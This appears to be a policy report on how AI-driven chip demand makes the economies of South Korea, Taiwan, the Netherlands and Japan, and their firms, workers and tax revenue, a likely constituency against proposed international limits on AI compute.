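# Chip-producing economies and the politics of limiting AI compute: Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan

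## What the four economies sell and what a limit on compute would restrict

Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan make most of the advanced chips, memory and chipmaking machines that artificial intelligence (AI) depends on. Training and running AI systems takes large amounts of processing capacity, known as compute. Most of this compute comes from AI accelerators, chips for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as the data-centre processors of the American company Nvidia.

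Very few factories can produce advanced AI chips, so hardware is an obvious place to limit AI. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. Some researchers who fear that developers will lose control of their AI systems propose treaties that would cap compute worldwide. Compute restraint means any deliberate limit on who may obtain AI computing power, how much anyone may use, or how many chips factories may make.

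AI demand now drives much of the four economies' export growth. Their firms, workers, shareholders and governments could therefore become a constituency against limits on compute, meaning a group with a shared material stake in the policy and some means of influencing it. Whether they do depends on what each economy sells, which of those sales a given limit would stop, and whether the people who would lose money act together.

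### From the lithography machine to the data centre

Making the circuits of Nvidia's B300, a current accelerator, begins with lithography, in which a machine uses light to project a pattern onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML builds EUV machines. Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV* describes them as roughly the size of a bus and priced at about $150 million each. A rival would also have to replace ASML's suppliers. The Machine Behind AI, an online compilation of industry estimates that deserves some caution, puts the time needed to replace the German firm Carl Zeiss SMT, the only maker of the optics, at more than ten years.

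Losing access to EUV machines sets a chipmaker back, but it can still use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. China's SMIC reportedly used DUV equipment to make seven-nanometre chips. ASML dominates the DUV market too, but Japan's Nikon had 9% of the market for the most capable DUV machines in Lin's data, which date from about 2021.

Japan supplies tools and materials for the steps around exposure. Before exposure, a coating machine spreads light-sensitive resist on the wafer. Two Japanese firms, Tokyo Electron and Screen, held 96% of the market for these machines in Lin's figures, and Japan made 53% of advanced photomasks, the plates that carry the circuit pattern. Japan also leads in ultra-pure materials, according to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, which counts more than 50 points in the chip supply chain where one region holds over 65% of the world market. Some Japanese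 positions look durable. *The Machine Behind AI* estimates that replacing Ajinomoto, the sole maker of an insulating film for advanced chip substrates, would take over five years, and it lists Japan's Advantest as the supplier of test equipment for SK hynix's memory. Japan's position in wafer-handling tools looks weaker than its 88% market share suggests, because Lin notes that the technology is relatively simple and that the United States, South Korea, Taiwan, France and China also make it.

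TSMC processes the wafer in Taiwan. It is the largest foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing hardware, estimates that TSMC does about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that Nvidia's annual report also names Samsung as a foundry. Samsung is therefore an alternative, but it lacks TSMC's volume, and moving a chip to another foundry means redesigning it for a different process.

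The B300 carries 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. Only three firms sell HBM in quantity. In the second quarter of 2026, SK hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%, according to estimates in EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026), which add up to 101% because of rounding. One quarter earlier, SK hynix had 58% and Samsung 21%.

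Technical trouble was part of the background to this fast swing. According to the Korean journalist 권 (2026) in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, the market researcher TrendForce reported that SK hynix had problems with the data signals of its newest memory, which delayed customers' approval. But the business stayed in South Korea, and the two Korean firms' combined share rose from 79% to 83%. Buyers can replace one Korean supplier with the other within months, but they can replace South Korea only to the extent that Micron can expand. China's CXMT is further from being an alternative. It had 9% of the whole market for DRAM, the type of memory chip stacked to make HBM, in the third quarter of 2026. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) relays a forecast that CXMT's share will fall as Korean makers deliver more premium HBM.

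TSMC then mounts the processor and memory side by side on a thin silicon layer, using a packaging process called CoWoS. It has about 90% of this market. Packaging was the tightest bottleneck in AI hardware in late 2024, but Epoch AI's figures suggest that an experienced firm can expand capacity quickly. Capacity rose from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 two years later. Several contract manufacturers, including Taiwan's Hon Hai and Wistron, then build the accelerators into data-centre servers in several countries.

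These suppliers have different kinds of leverage. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, uses a standard result from production theory: if an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in its price raises that cost by θ%. For gallium, a metal that chips need in tiny amounts, θ is close to zero, and Akimitsu concludes that the danger is losing the input, whatever its price. Much the same should hold for a specialised resist or film. It does not hold for HBM. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts memory at about two-thirds of the component cost of leading AI chips by the end of 2025, so a 10% rise in HBM prices adds nearly 7% to that cost, which gives Korean memory makers leverage through price as well as supply.

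This concentration is not permanent. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Yoon et al., 2026) reports sharply different assessments of China. One analyst places its chipmaking generations behind in key segments, while another finds its domestic chips approaching parity with recent Western designs. If the second assessment is right, producers elsewhere have a further reason to worry about limits that bind them but not their Chinese competitors.

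### Three forms of limit

Destination controls ban sales to named countries or firms, or require a license for them, and leave other sales free. In December 2024 the US Department of Commerce announced sweeping controls on technology that China could use to make AI chips (Park 2026, *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*). The controls covered Korean memory through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods that firms elsewhere make with US technology. Samsung shipped an estimated $1.4 billion of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to Chinese customers that month. According to Epoch AI, the controls then effectively closed the Chinese market, and by the second half of 2025 the four leading American chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) were taking nearly all the world's HBM. Selling to other buyers worked out well for the memory makers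 because HBM was scarce. When demand is weak, or when a toolmaker's customers are mostly Chinese, the seller may be unable to replace lost sales.

Caps on use limit how much compute a training run, a data centre or a country may use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Some models that existed in 2025 were trained with more compute than that. People could keep using existing models, so some demand for chips would remain, but one large reason to buy more would disappear. Because the rule would apply to everyone, producers would have no other customers for the unsold chips and would probably face both lower volumes and lower prices.

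*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes production quotas in its plan for a global "pause button" on AI training. Quotas reduce the supply of chips without reducing demand, so prices rise. A producer that sells 10% fewer chips keeps its revenue if the price rises by about 11%, and it may even gain, since sellers under a quota can collect what economists call a quota rent.

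*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds production caps in only two, the pause-button plan and the draft by Scher and colleagues. The draft would halt production at plants that inspectors cannot monitor, rather than set a numerical quota. It also includes the training ban and controls on transfers of chips and equipment. A Korean memory maker could reasonably object to one of these measures and be indifferent to another.

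The forms of limit also differ in whose consent they need. ASML's machines and TSMC's factories have no ready substitute, so a production cap would hardly work without the consent of the Dutch government and the authorities in Taiwan. A cap on use can begin in the countries that host the data centres. Producers have the least direct control over a cap on use, and they could lose the most from it.

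### Derived demand

Chipmakers buy lithography machines because they expect to sell chips, and they sell AI chips because other companies are building data centres. Economists call this derived demand. The chain starts with the hyperscalers, the few companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta that build the largest data centres. They order accelerators, the accelerator companies order wafers and memory, and the manufacturers of those order machines.

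The links between buyers and chip suppliers are sometimes very direct. North American cloud companies ordered extra server memory in the third quarter of 2026, on top of multi-year contracts they had just negotiated, and world DRAM revenue rose 24.5% in three months, according to TrendForce data reported in *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장* (박, 2026). Epoch AI cites reports that big customers have offered to pay for SK hynix's new production lines, including the ASML machines in them.

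Toolmakers are the most exposed to a change in the pace of growth. A chip factory can maintain its output with modest replacement purchases and needs many new machines only when it expands. The Machine Behind AI attributes to Tim Archer, chief executive of the American toolmaker Lam Research, a rule of thumb of roughly $8 billion in chipmaking equipment for every $100 billion of incremental data-centre investment. If "incremental" means growth from one year to the next, and hyperscalers raise their spending from $400 billion to $500 billion, toolmakers receive $8 billion of orders for expansion. If spending then stays at $500 billion, chip sales hold steady but these orders stop. Real orders arrive with delays and would not follow this pattern exactly, but a limit that only stopped the growth of compute could hurt ASML or Tokyo Electron before it hurt TSMC.

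Long-term contracts partly protect some sellers. SK hynix has such agreements with 14 large customers, covering at least half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to UA.News' *Global NAND revenue rose 23% in the third quarter of 2026*, citing the Korea Herald. The agreements help if a customer changes its mind, but it is much less clear that they would survive a legal ban on using the chips.

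### Gross exports, value added and the AI share

Export statistics are the usual evidence for how much an economy depends on AI, but they overstate it because they include the full price of a good each time it crosses a border, even the parts that came from abroad. Value added includes only the wages, profits and other income that an economy's own production creates.

Suppose a Korean firm ships $4,000 of memory to Taiwan. A Taiwanese firm adds $2,000 of fabrication and packaging and exports the finished accelerator for $6,000. Gross exports come to $10,000, of which Taiwan appears to account for $6,000. The goods are worth $6,000 in all, and Taiwan added a third of that. The Korean $4,000 needs trimming too, since it contains Japanese materials and part of the cost of Dutch machines. (The numbers are invented, though the two-thirds share for memory follows Epoch AI's estimate.)

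Trade figures can also hide an economy's exposure to a limit on compute. A Dutch machine shipped to a Korean memory plant is recorded as machinery, with nothing to link it to an American data centre. Akimitsu cites research on production networks which finds that measured exposure to foreign shocks is too low because it misses such indirect links.

Not all chips are AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that the four American designers took more than 90% of the world's HBM and CoWoS packaging by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. Much of the rest went into phones, personal computers and networking equipment. AI's share of memory sales is harder to estimate. The investment bank Bernstein estimated third-quarter 2026 HBM sales at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK hynix, while TrendForce put the two firms' total DRAM revenue at about $128 billion. Together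 these figures imply that HBM was about 13% of DRAM revenue, though the ratio is rough because the estimates come from different analysts. Some of the other 87% also depends on AI, since cloud companies' orders for ordinary server memory drove up its price. The AI share is therefore somewhere between 13% and 100%, and a cap on use would affect much more than HBM.

### From a stake to a political force

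Having money at stake does not make people act. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, examined when individuals who share an interest will each find it worthwhile to bear the costs of pursuing it. A lobbying victory benefits every member of the group, including those who did nothing, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. Olson's condition for a member to act alone is that

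F > C / V

where V is the total gain to the group, F the member's fraction of that gain, and C the cost of obtaining it. Say a compute limit would cost chip producers $10 billion and a campaign to stop it costs $50 million. Any member with more than 0.5% of the loss gains by paying for the whole campaign. A firm that faces 40% of it will hardly hesitate. A small shareholder with one ten-millionth of it would lose $1,000, and does nothing.

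E. E. Schattschneider observed that in American tariff politics, opposing interests of about equal size put very unequal pressure on Congress. Knowledge Problem's *Concentrated Benefits and Dispersed Costs* reproduces the passage. Chip production fits this pattern closely. Akimitsu's concentration indices convert to the equivalent of about 1.2 equal-sized firms for advanced packaging and 2.4 for HBM, against nearly 9 for the use of leading AI models. But the benefit that advocates of restraint claim, a lower risk of catastrophe, is spread over everyone alive.

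The theory allows for other outcomes. Large groups can organise when membership brings private benefits, as in many trade unions. Concentrated producers do not always oppose limits. According to Econlib, many of the lobbies Olson studied wanted restrictions on competition, and a production cap might appeal to a chipmaker for the same reason. A well-organised group can also lose, particularly to a government concerned about security.

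Four questions follow for every case:

1. Is there a stake? Value added, profits, jobs or tax revenue from AI count for more than gross exports.
2. Does the group see the limit as a threat to that stake? A firm that expects to sell the same chips elsewhere may not.
3. Is the group organised? Lobbying records, formal submissions, union campaigns and official protests are evidence of this. A fall in share prices is not; it supports only an inference about what shareholders want.
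4. Did the group change policy? A government may soften a rule after companies complain and still have done so for reasons of its own, so the timing alone settles little.

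## South Korea: when memory chips become half of all exports

South Korea's exports reached a record $121.64 billion in November 2026. Semiconductors made up $62.98 billion of that, or 51.8%. Hürriyet Daily News reported official annual growth rates of 100.2% for total exports and 264.9% for chip exports, which imply that chips earned about $17.3 billion out of $60.8 billion in November 2025, or 28%. Over the year, chip exports rose by $45.7 billion and all exports by $60.9 billion, so chips supplied three quarters of the increase. The Korea Times' *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales* gives slightly different figures for the year before, but they produce the same share.

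Other exports also grew, by 35%. Some of that growth came from AI too, since computer exports rose 410% to $7.13 billion as cloud companies built data centres. Other exports grew by about 22% excluding computers, and by about 17% excluding petroleum products as well, which rose 87% in a year of higher oil prices. Car exports fell slightly.

Gross domestic product (GDP) is a better guide than gross exports to what Korea earns from chips, because it counts only value added. Computers, electronics and optical products, the category that includes chips, made up 20.7% of GDP in the first half of 2026, nearly three times the 2022–2025 average of 7.5%, as 이 (2026) reports in *한은, 내년 성장률 4.1%로 '껑충'⋯낙관 시나리오도 뛰어넘게 한 '반도체'*. That share of GDP is still less than half as large as chips' share of exports.

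### Price and volume

Most of the increase seems to have come from higher prices. The Bank of Korea (BOK), the central bank, raised its growth forecasts in August 2026 partly because chip prices and volumes had both beaten its expectations. It said prices had mattered more (임 and 이 (2026), *성장률 3.3%로 끌어올린 반도체…한은 "내년 상반기까지 호황"*).

SK hynix's accounts suggest that most of its recent revenue growth came from higher prices. Its revenue rose 32% between the second and third quarters of 2026. Over the same period, its prices rose by a percentage in the high twenties for DRAM and in the mid-twenties for NAND, the type of memory used for storage, according to Hardwareluxx's *SK hynix weiter mit historischen Umsatz- und Gewinnrekorden* (2026). Dividing out the price increases leaves only about 4% growth from larger volumes and a shift towards more expensive products. The true figure is somewhat higher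 because exchange-rate movements reduced revenue. One quarter at one company is weak evidence for a full year of national exports, and SK hynix expected to ship about 25% more DRAM in the fourth quarter, so volume probably contributed more by November.

The national accounts also show the large gap between income growth and output growth that one would expect when export prices soar. Real GDP measures output at constant prices, so it does not rise when a factory sells the same chips at twice the price. Gross domestic income also reflects what that output can buy abroad. It grew 13.2% in the first quarter of 2026 and 15.7% in the second, according to The Korea Times' *Korea likely to continue solid growth driven by robust chip exports* (2026). GDP grew only 3.8% in the first half of the year.

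Because so much of the gain comes from price, a cap on the use of compute could do serious damage by lowering prices, even if no Korean factory closed. In the third quarter, SK hynix (2026) reported revenue of 104.6 trillion won and an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won, which implies operating costs of 21.3 trillion won. If prices halved while volumes and costs stayed the same, the profit would fall 63% to 31 trillion won. A production quota would instead raise prices and might leave the company better off.

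### Growth forecasts and an AI downturn

In February 2026 the Bank of Korea expected the economy to grow by 2.0% that year and 1.8% in 2027. By November its forecasts were 3.9% and 4.1%. The last revision to the 2027 forecast, from 2.9% to 4.1%, was the largest the bank had made to a next-year forecast since it began publishing them in 2008, according to The Korea Times' *BOK sharply upgrades 2027 growth forecast to 4.1% from 2.9%* (2026).

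Part of that revision comes from how statisticians weight each industry by its share of the economy, updating the weights every year. Information technology (IT) manufacturing went from 9% of the economy in 2025 to more than 20% in 2026, largely because of chip prices. If the industry's output grows by 10%, it adds 0.9 percentage points to national growth with the old weight and 2 points with the new one. 홍 (2026) reports in *한은 성장률 '확' 높인 이유⋯"IT 제조업 비중 2배 이상 ↑"* that BOK officials deny this is a statistical illusion, arguing that the old weights would understate an industry that has become more important. But the new weights also make national growth more sensitive to a slowdown in chips.

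Official estimates of growth without the industry predate most of the upward revisions to the overall forecast. In January 2026 Rhee Chang-yong, then the BOK's governor, put growth excluding IT at 1.4%, when the overall forecast was 1.8%. He said that such an uneven recovery was hardly "sustainable or complete", according to IANS's *Economic growth sans IT sector projected at 1.4 pc in 2026* (2026). In February he left the figure at 1.4% although the overall forecast had risen to 2.0%. Both estimates assume a chip boom, when bonuses, taxes and factory construction support other businesses, so they cannot show what would happen if the boom ended.

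The BOK has built several scenarios for that. In the one closest to a physical limit on compute, from February, AI earns less than investors hoped, power shortages hold up data centres, and growth in the volume of Korean chip exports slows to about 3% in 2027. The economy grows by 1.5% that year instead of 1.8%, according to 아시아경제's *올해 성장 전망 상향, 반도체가 다했다…경상흑자 1700억달러 '대폭 상향'*. In October the bank estimated for the lawmaker Ahn Do-geol that if American technology companies slowed their spending and Korean chip prices fell by 10%, chip exports in 2027 would be $50 billion to $100 billion lower than forecast, and economic growth about 0.4 percentage points lower (Reuters' *Bank of Korea warns country’s chip exports could fall*).

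The harshest scenario dates from November and combines delayed AI investment, tighter finance and more memory from Chinese factories. Memory prices are 15% below the main forecast in 2027 and 51% below it in 2028. Growth is 3.4% instead of 4.1% in 2027, and 2.1% instead of 3.0% in 2028. Exports still exceed $1 trillion in 2027 and are around $900 billion in 2028 (홍 (2026), *한은 "반도체 복합 충격 와도 내년 3%대 성장·수출 1조달러"*).

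These losses look surprisingly small. In the November scenario, they compound over both years to leave output only about 1.5% below the main forecast by 2028, even though memory prices halve. One reason is that real GDP does not directly measure a fall in prices, which would appear mainly in profits, tax revenue and the trade balance. Another is that the BOK expects AI to keep raising demand for memory over the longer term, which limits the damage. A lasting legal cap on compute would remove much of that demand growth, so Korea could lose far more than in any scenario the bank has modelled.

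The bank's main worries are commercial and do not include regulation of AI. It lists four things that could end the boom: AI services that take too long to make money, technology companies that run short of finance, a surge in chip supply, and memory so expensive that buyers cut back.

### Samsung and SK hynix

Samsung and SK hynix collect most of the chip industry's profits. Samsung made an operating profit of 107.4 trillion won ($80 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, and its chip division earned 106.5 trillion of that, according to ANI's *Samsung Electronics posts record USD 80.19 billion operating profit*. Xinhua's *S. Korea forecasts record tax revenue in 2026 amid semiconductor boom* (2026) puts the two companies' expected combined profit for 2026 at 638 trillion won, seven times the 91 trillion won of 2025. Shin Hyun-song, who succeeded Rhee at the central bank, estimated the profits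 of all domestic chip companies at close to 700 trillion won, equivalent to more than a fifth of national income. With profits this large at risk, either company would find it worthwhile to fund a campaign against a compute cap on its own.

SK hynix's long-term contracts of up to five years give it some protection. The company says its DRAM and HBM are effectively sold out through 2029, but according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029*, that claim includes volumes still under negotiation. The agreements reflect market conditions, according to SK hynix's results statement, so they may protect volumes better than prices. Samsung has agreements with ten large customers, is negotiating with ten more, and wants commitments for 60–70% of its capacity through 2030.

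The contracts could also draw buyers into a dispute over limits on compute. A cloud company that has promised to buy memory until 2030 would not want a cap that left it with chips it could not use. This is an inference from the contracts, and it depends on whether they would release a buyer if the law changed.

Controls on where chips can be sold threaten different sales. Korea exported $30.62 billion of goods to China in November 2026, with chips among the main items, and $26.22 billion to the United States. Local media reported that the Chinese companies Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance were seeking long-term contracts for server memory, in some cases until 2035. Washington could tighten its controls to forbid such sales, but while memory is scarce, Samsung and SK hynix could sell much of it elsewhere. They have fewer options for their factories in China, which need American permission to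 bring in equipment.

### Bonuses tied to profits

Korean chip workers have a direct claim on these profits. In September 2025, SK hynix employees won a bonus scheme that removed a cap of 1,000% of base salary and set aside 10% of annual operating profit for staff (Liu and Seo (2026), *AI turned Samsung into a $1 trillion company*). SK hynix earned 98.2 trillion won in the first half of 2026 (The Korea Times (2026), *Chip boom set to push Korea's excess tax revenue above $37 billion*). With the third quarter, the total is about 182 trillion won, enough to put 18 trillion won into the bonus pool.

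Samsung still capped bonuses at 50% of annual pay. Its unions demanded an end to the cap, a 15% share of operating profit and a 7% wage rise. About 30,000 employees rallied at its Pyeongtaek site in April 2026, and a one-day action cut output at one factory by 58% during a night shift, as Thubron (2026) reports in *Samsung offered chip workers a $340,000 bonus to avoid a strike*. The unions then called an 18-day strike from 21 May. More than 48,000 people, nearly 40% of Samsung's Korean workforce, were ready to join. Prime Minister Kim Min-seok warned that a disruption would leave "deep scars across the national economy". Samsung and the unions reached a deal a few hours before the strike was due to start.

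About 74% of the chip workforce approved the deal, according to ETN's *Samsungin lakko peruuntui*. Samsung raised wages by 6.2% and agreed to pay 10.5% of the chip division's operating profit as a special bonus in shares, on top of a normal cash bonus. Employees may sell a third of the shares at once, another third after a year and the rest after two years. For the special bonus to be paid, Samsung's annual operating profit must exceed $133 billion in 2026–2028 and $67 billion in 2029–2035.

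These terms tie workers' pay to AI demand for a decade. Samsung comfortably passed the first threshold in 2026, with about 254 trillion won ($190 billion) of operating profit by the end of September. If a cap on compute pushed a later year's profit below the threshold, chip workers would lose that year's entire special bonus. A slump would affect workers on a fixed wage only if it threatened their jobs or the next pay round. The chip workers have also shown that they can organise quickly and that a threat to memory production gets the prime minister involved.

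ETN puts Samsung's average bonus at about $400,000 for memory workers, $110,000 for foundry workers and $4,000 for consumer electronics workers. Around 18,000 members left the union that made the deal, and it lost its majority status in early June, while a court in Suwon was still considering a challenge to the agreement (Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026)). The union for phone, television and appliance workers announced a 16 July rally against the chip workers' bonuses, according to TechNews' *不滿三星半導體員工獲優渥獎金，非晶片部門擬抗議* (2026).

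The split is about more than envy over pay, because Samsung's phone and appliance businesses buy memory. The device division lost 800 billion won in the third quarter while chip profits soared, and Thubron notes that expensive components were already hurting these businesses in the spring. A limit on AI that made memory cheaper would therefore help some Samsung employees and hurt others. But the loss in devices is tiny beside the profit in chips, so management would still have strong reason to side with the chip division.

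By July the bonus demands had spread to carmakers and heavy industry. The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026) reports that some unions there also asked for protection against AI taking their members' jobs. Korean labour therefore has reasons to favour some restrictions on AI, though these would govern how employers use it and need not reduce the world's computing power.

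### Shareholders

The companies are paying far more to shareholders than to staff. SK hynix plans to return roughly 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, nearly seven times the previous year's amount, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. This includes over 30 trillion won in cash dividends and over 60 trillion won to buy back and cancel its own shares. Samsung aims to return 90 trillion to 110 trillion won. The two companies' returns would total about 200 trillion won, close to a third of their combined expected operating profit.

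The sums are noticeable but modest for a small investor. On 28 October 2026, after SK hynix announced its results, Samsung's shares rose 9% to 242,000 won. Someone with 100 shares gained about 2 million won, or $1,500, in a day, and was due another 460,000 won from Samsung's third-quarter dividend. Small shareholders can leave any lobbying to Samsung's management, which shares their interest in high memory prices and has much more money.

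Shareholders can also matter as voters and consumers. Household spending fell 0.2% in the third quarter while the economy grew by 1%, and Shin partly blamed the weak spending on a sell-off in AI-related chip shares. How far such losses spread depends on how many households own the shares and how much the National Pension Service, the state pension fund, has invested in them. Through the fund, pension savers who have never bought chip shares could still have a stake in memory prices.

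### Tax revenue and the Future Fund

The finance ministry expects to collect a record 478.6 trillion won in tax in 2026, 104.7 trillion won more than in 2025. Corporate tax accounts for half of that increase, according to The Korea Times' *Tax revenue estimated to hit record high in 2026 on chip boom* (2026). Income tax receipts are also rising, partly because of bonuses at chipmakers, and heavy share trading has raised revenue from the securities transaction tax. Companies pay part of their corporate tax the following year, so the chip boom's full effect on revenue is delayed. The ministry forecasts 216.7 trillion won of corporate tax for 2027, compared with 136.4 trillion won in 2026. Corporate tax would then bring in more than personal income tax, as Park (2026) reports in *Korea's corporate tax revenue to top $149 bil. in 2027*.

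A large part of the money may go into a Future Fund, which the government plans to launch in 2027. The plan defines windfall revenue as tax above the long-term trend because of a boom or structural change, and surplus revenue as tax above the official forecast. Projected windfalls of 162.3 trillion won and a projected surplus of 56.2 trillion won add up to 218.5 trillion won. By September 2026 the government had sent a bill to the National Assembly, but ministries were still discussing how to use the surplus.

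Their decision could affect Korea's attitude to limits on AI compute. If the fund saves the money and pays it out slowly, public spending will depend less on next year's memory prices, and such limits will be easier to bear. If the money goes quickly into popular programmes, the people who benefit will have a reason to want the boom to continue.

### The investment programme of June 2026

On 29 June 2026 President Lee Jae Myung, alongside the chairmen of Samsung and SK hynix, announced a national programme for semiconductors, AI data centres and "physical AI", meaning robots and other machines that run on AI. "We must secure the core elements of AI faster than any other country," he said, as quoted in Reuters' *Samsung, SK Hynix back South Korea's $576 billion AI-chip investment plan* (2026). The programme centres on four chip plants in the southwest, two for each company, at a cost of 800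 trillion won ($518 billion). Another 81 trillion won is to go into chip packaging near Seoul.

The location gives the plan regional support. AP's *South Korean Tech Giants to Build a $518 Billion Chipmaking Hub* (2026) explains that the southwest has few large industries and has long been a political base of Lee's Democratic Party. The companies gave no completion dates, but SK hynix took nine years to establish its main manufacturing cluster south of Seoul. At that pace, the new plants would open around 2035, so the region's hopes depend on AI demand lasting well into the next decade.

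The programme also exposes Korea to compute limits as a user of AI chips. The government wants 8.4 gigawatts of AI data-centre capacity in Korea by 2029 and 18.4 gigawatts by 2035, according to *South Korea unveils $1T investment plans, including new semiconductor production base* (ul Khaliq and Gokce, 2026). A worldwide cap on compute use would then restrict Korea's use of its own data centres as well as reduce its memory makers' sales abroad.

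The day after the announcement, Samsung's vice chairman Jun Young-hyun asked the government for more nuclear power, more long-term electricity contracts and new gas-fired plants. He said at an event in Gwangju that large investment plans "have limits if pursued by individual companies alone" (The Korea Herald's *Samsung, SK hynix say Yongin won't be enough for AI era*). This is documented lobbying by companies with good access to the president. Jun wanted public help with expansion, and his requests did not concern restrictions on AI.

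### Positions on limiting compute

The other public demands described here are not positions for or against a cap on computing power either. Unions have bargained over bonuses and job security, and the finance ministry has been working out how to save or spend its windfall. Korean opposition to a cap is an inference from the money at stake, although a well-founded one for the two chipmakers and their memory workers. Lee also wants to secure AI's core elements before other countries do, which would be hard to reconcile with a low national ceiling on compute. But that is a goal for domestic investment, and it does not settle how his government would respond to a treaty that bound everyone.

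Korean officials watch foreign restrictions for their effect on chip sales. In November 2026 the Korea Institute for International Economic Policy, a state research institute, considered whether the Democratic Party's victory in the American midterm elections would hold back data centres. Its researcher Kim Hyeok-jung did not expect the result to change regulation greatly. Texas, where much of the construction has taken place, had already announced stricter reviews of power and water use under its Republican governor. Kim expected the chip shortage to last at least through 2027, according to 세계일보's *대외연, 2027년 세계경제 성장률 종전보다 0.1%P 높은 3.2% 전망* (2026). In these comments he treated limits on data centres as a business risk and did not call for Korea to resist them.

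### Dependence as a danger

Some of the strongest warnings about the chip boom have come from the Bank of Korea. In November 2025 its research director, Lee Ji-ho, said that growth of 1.4% outside IT manufacturing could not count as "good growth", and he worried about a widening gap between large exporters and smaller domestic firms (아시아경제's *한은 "반도체 호조에 내년 성장률 전망 높여…경제양극화 심화, 좋은 성장 아냐"* (2025)). The boom has since become much larger, but the gap remains. In November 2026 a later research director, Lee Dong-ryeol, said that chips had so far done little for other industries and that the sector creates relatively few jobs. The bank has also raised interest rates three times in 2026 to contain inflation, which directly raises costs for households that have debts and received no chip bonus.

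Shin is more optimistic. The industry's profits "will not disappear into a black hole", he said, because taxes, dividends and investment will carry them into the wider economy. The bank expects household spending to grow by 2.4% in 2027, up from 1.8% in 2026. If he is right, many more people will come to depend on the boom, including many outside the chip industry, and they will have a reason to resist a compute cap.

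The dangers of depending on chips can support opposite policies. A government that fears a collapse in memory prices may resist any measure that could cause one. It may also save its windfall and build up other industries, which would make a later limit on compute less costly. The BOK thinks the economy is unlikely to return to its earlier structure in any case. Its forecaster Park Chang-hyun expects IT manufacturing's share of GDP to stay in the mid-teens even if chip prices fall, well above the 9% of 2025.

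## Taiwan: growth, security and reliance on American data-centre spending

Taiwan's statistics office forecast on 27 November that the country's economy would grow by 13.28% in 2026, more than three times as fast as South Korea's. That would be the fastest growth since 1978, according to EconoTimes' *Taiwan Raises 2026 Real GDP Forecast to 13.28% on AI Demand* (2026). A year earlier, the office had expected 3.54%.

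The office made its first big revision in February 2026, citing a large rise in cloud companies' spending on AI (Hung and Kao, 2026). Other forecasters also underestimated growth. Taiwan's central bank (2025) expected 3.67%, and the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research (TIER) was still raising its estimate in November, according to EconoTimes' *TIER Raises Taiwan's 2026 GDP Estimate to 12.34% on AI Demand* (2026).

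| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Expected growth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Statistics office | 3.54% |
| December 2025 | Central bank | 3.67% |
| February 2026 | Statistics office | 7.71% |
| July 2026 | TIER | 10.38% |
| August 2026 | Statistics office | 11.05% |
| 9 November 2026 | TIER | 12.34% |
| 27 November 2026 | Statistics office | 13.28% |

Most of the error came from exports. In November 2025 the statistics office expected them to grow by 6.32% in 2026. It now expects them to grow by 46.67%, to $938.6 billion, according to UDN's *今年經濟成長率上修13.28%創48年新高 明年6.51%迎戰AI變數*. For 2027 the office forecasts that exports will rise another 18.63% and the economy will grow by 6.51%.

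### Output, prices and imports

Taiwan's boom seems to come mostly from higher output, unlike South Korea's, which came mostly from higher memory prices. Taiwan's real GDP grew 8.68% in 2025, according to the central bank's annual report (*114 年中央銀行年報*). Real national income, which also reflects export and import prices, grew only slightly faster, at 9.59%, whereas South Korea's far outpaced its GDP in the first half of 2026. Prices may have become more important in Taiwan since then, because the statistics office says shortages have made memory and chip substrates more expensive (ABC Color, *Taiwán prevé un crecimiento del PIB del 13,28 % en 2026*, 2026).

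Taiwan's exports contain a lot of imported parts. In 2025, exports added 20 percentage points to economic growth and imports subtracted 13.4, for a net contribution of 6.7 points. If weaker orders had slowed export growth by ten percentage points that year, and imports had slowed in proportion, economic growth would have been roughly 2 points lower. The loss would probably have been larger, since exporters would also have built fewer factories. Private investment, much of it by chip companies, contributed another 2.3 points to growth in 2025.

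### Dependence on American buyers

The United States bought 30.9% of Taiwan's exports in 2025, up from 23.4% a year earlier, and overtook China and Hong Kong, whose share fell to 26.6%. The central bank attributes the change to American AI data centres, which need Taiwanese graphics cards and servers. During 2025, expected spending by Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon rose from about $320 billion to over $400 billion. Taiwan's trade surplus with the United States was $150.1 billion, almost all of its $157.1 billion total.

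Some of Taiwan's exports to other countries also depend on American buyers. Mexico took only 3.4% of Taiwan's exports in 2025 but accounted for 3 percentage points of their 34.9% growth, probably because Taiwanese companies assemble servers there for American customers.

As China's share of Taiwan's exports shrinks, controls on sales to China put less of Taiwan's income at risk. A cap on how much compute American companies may use would now do more damage than those controls, and Taiwan would struggle to find other buyers on the same scale.

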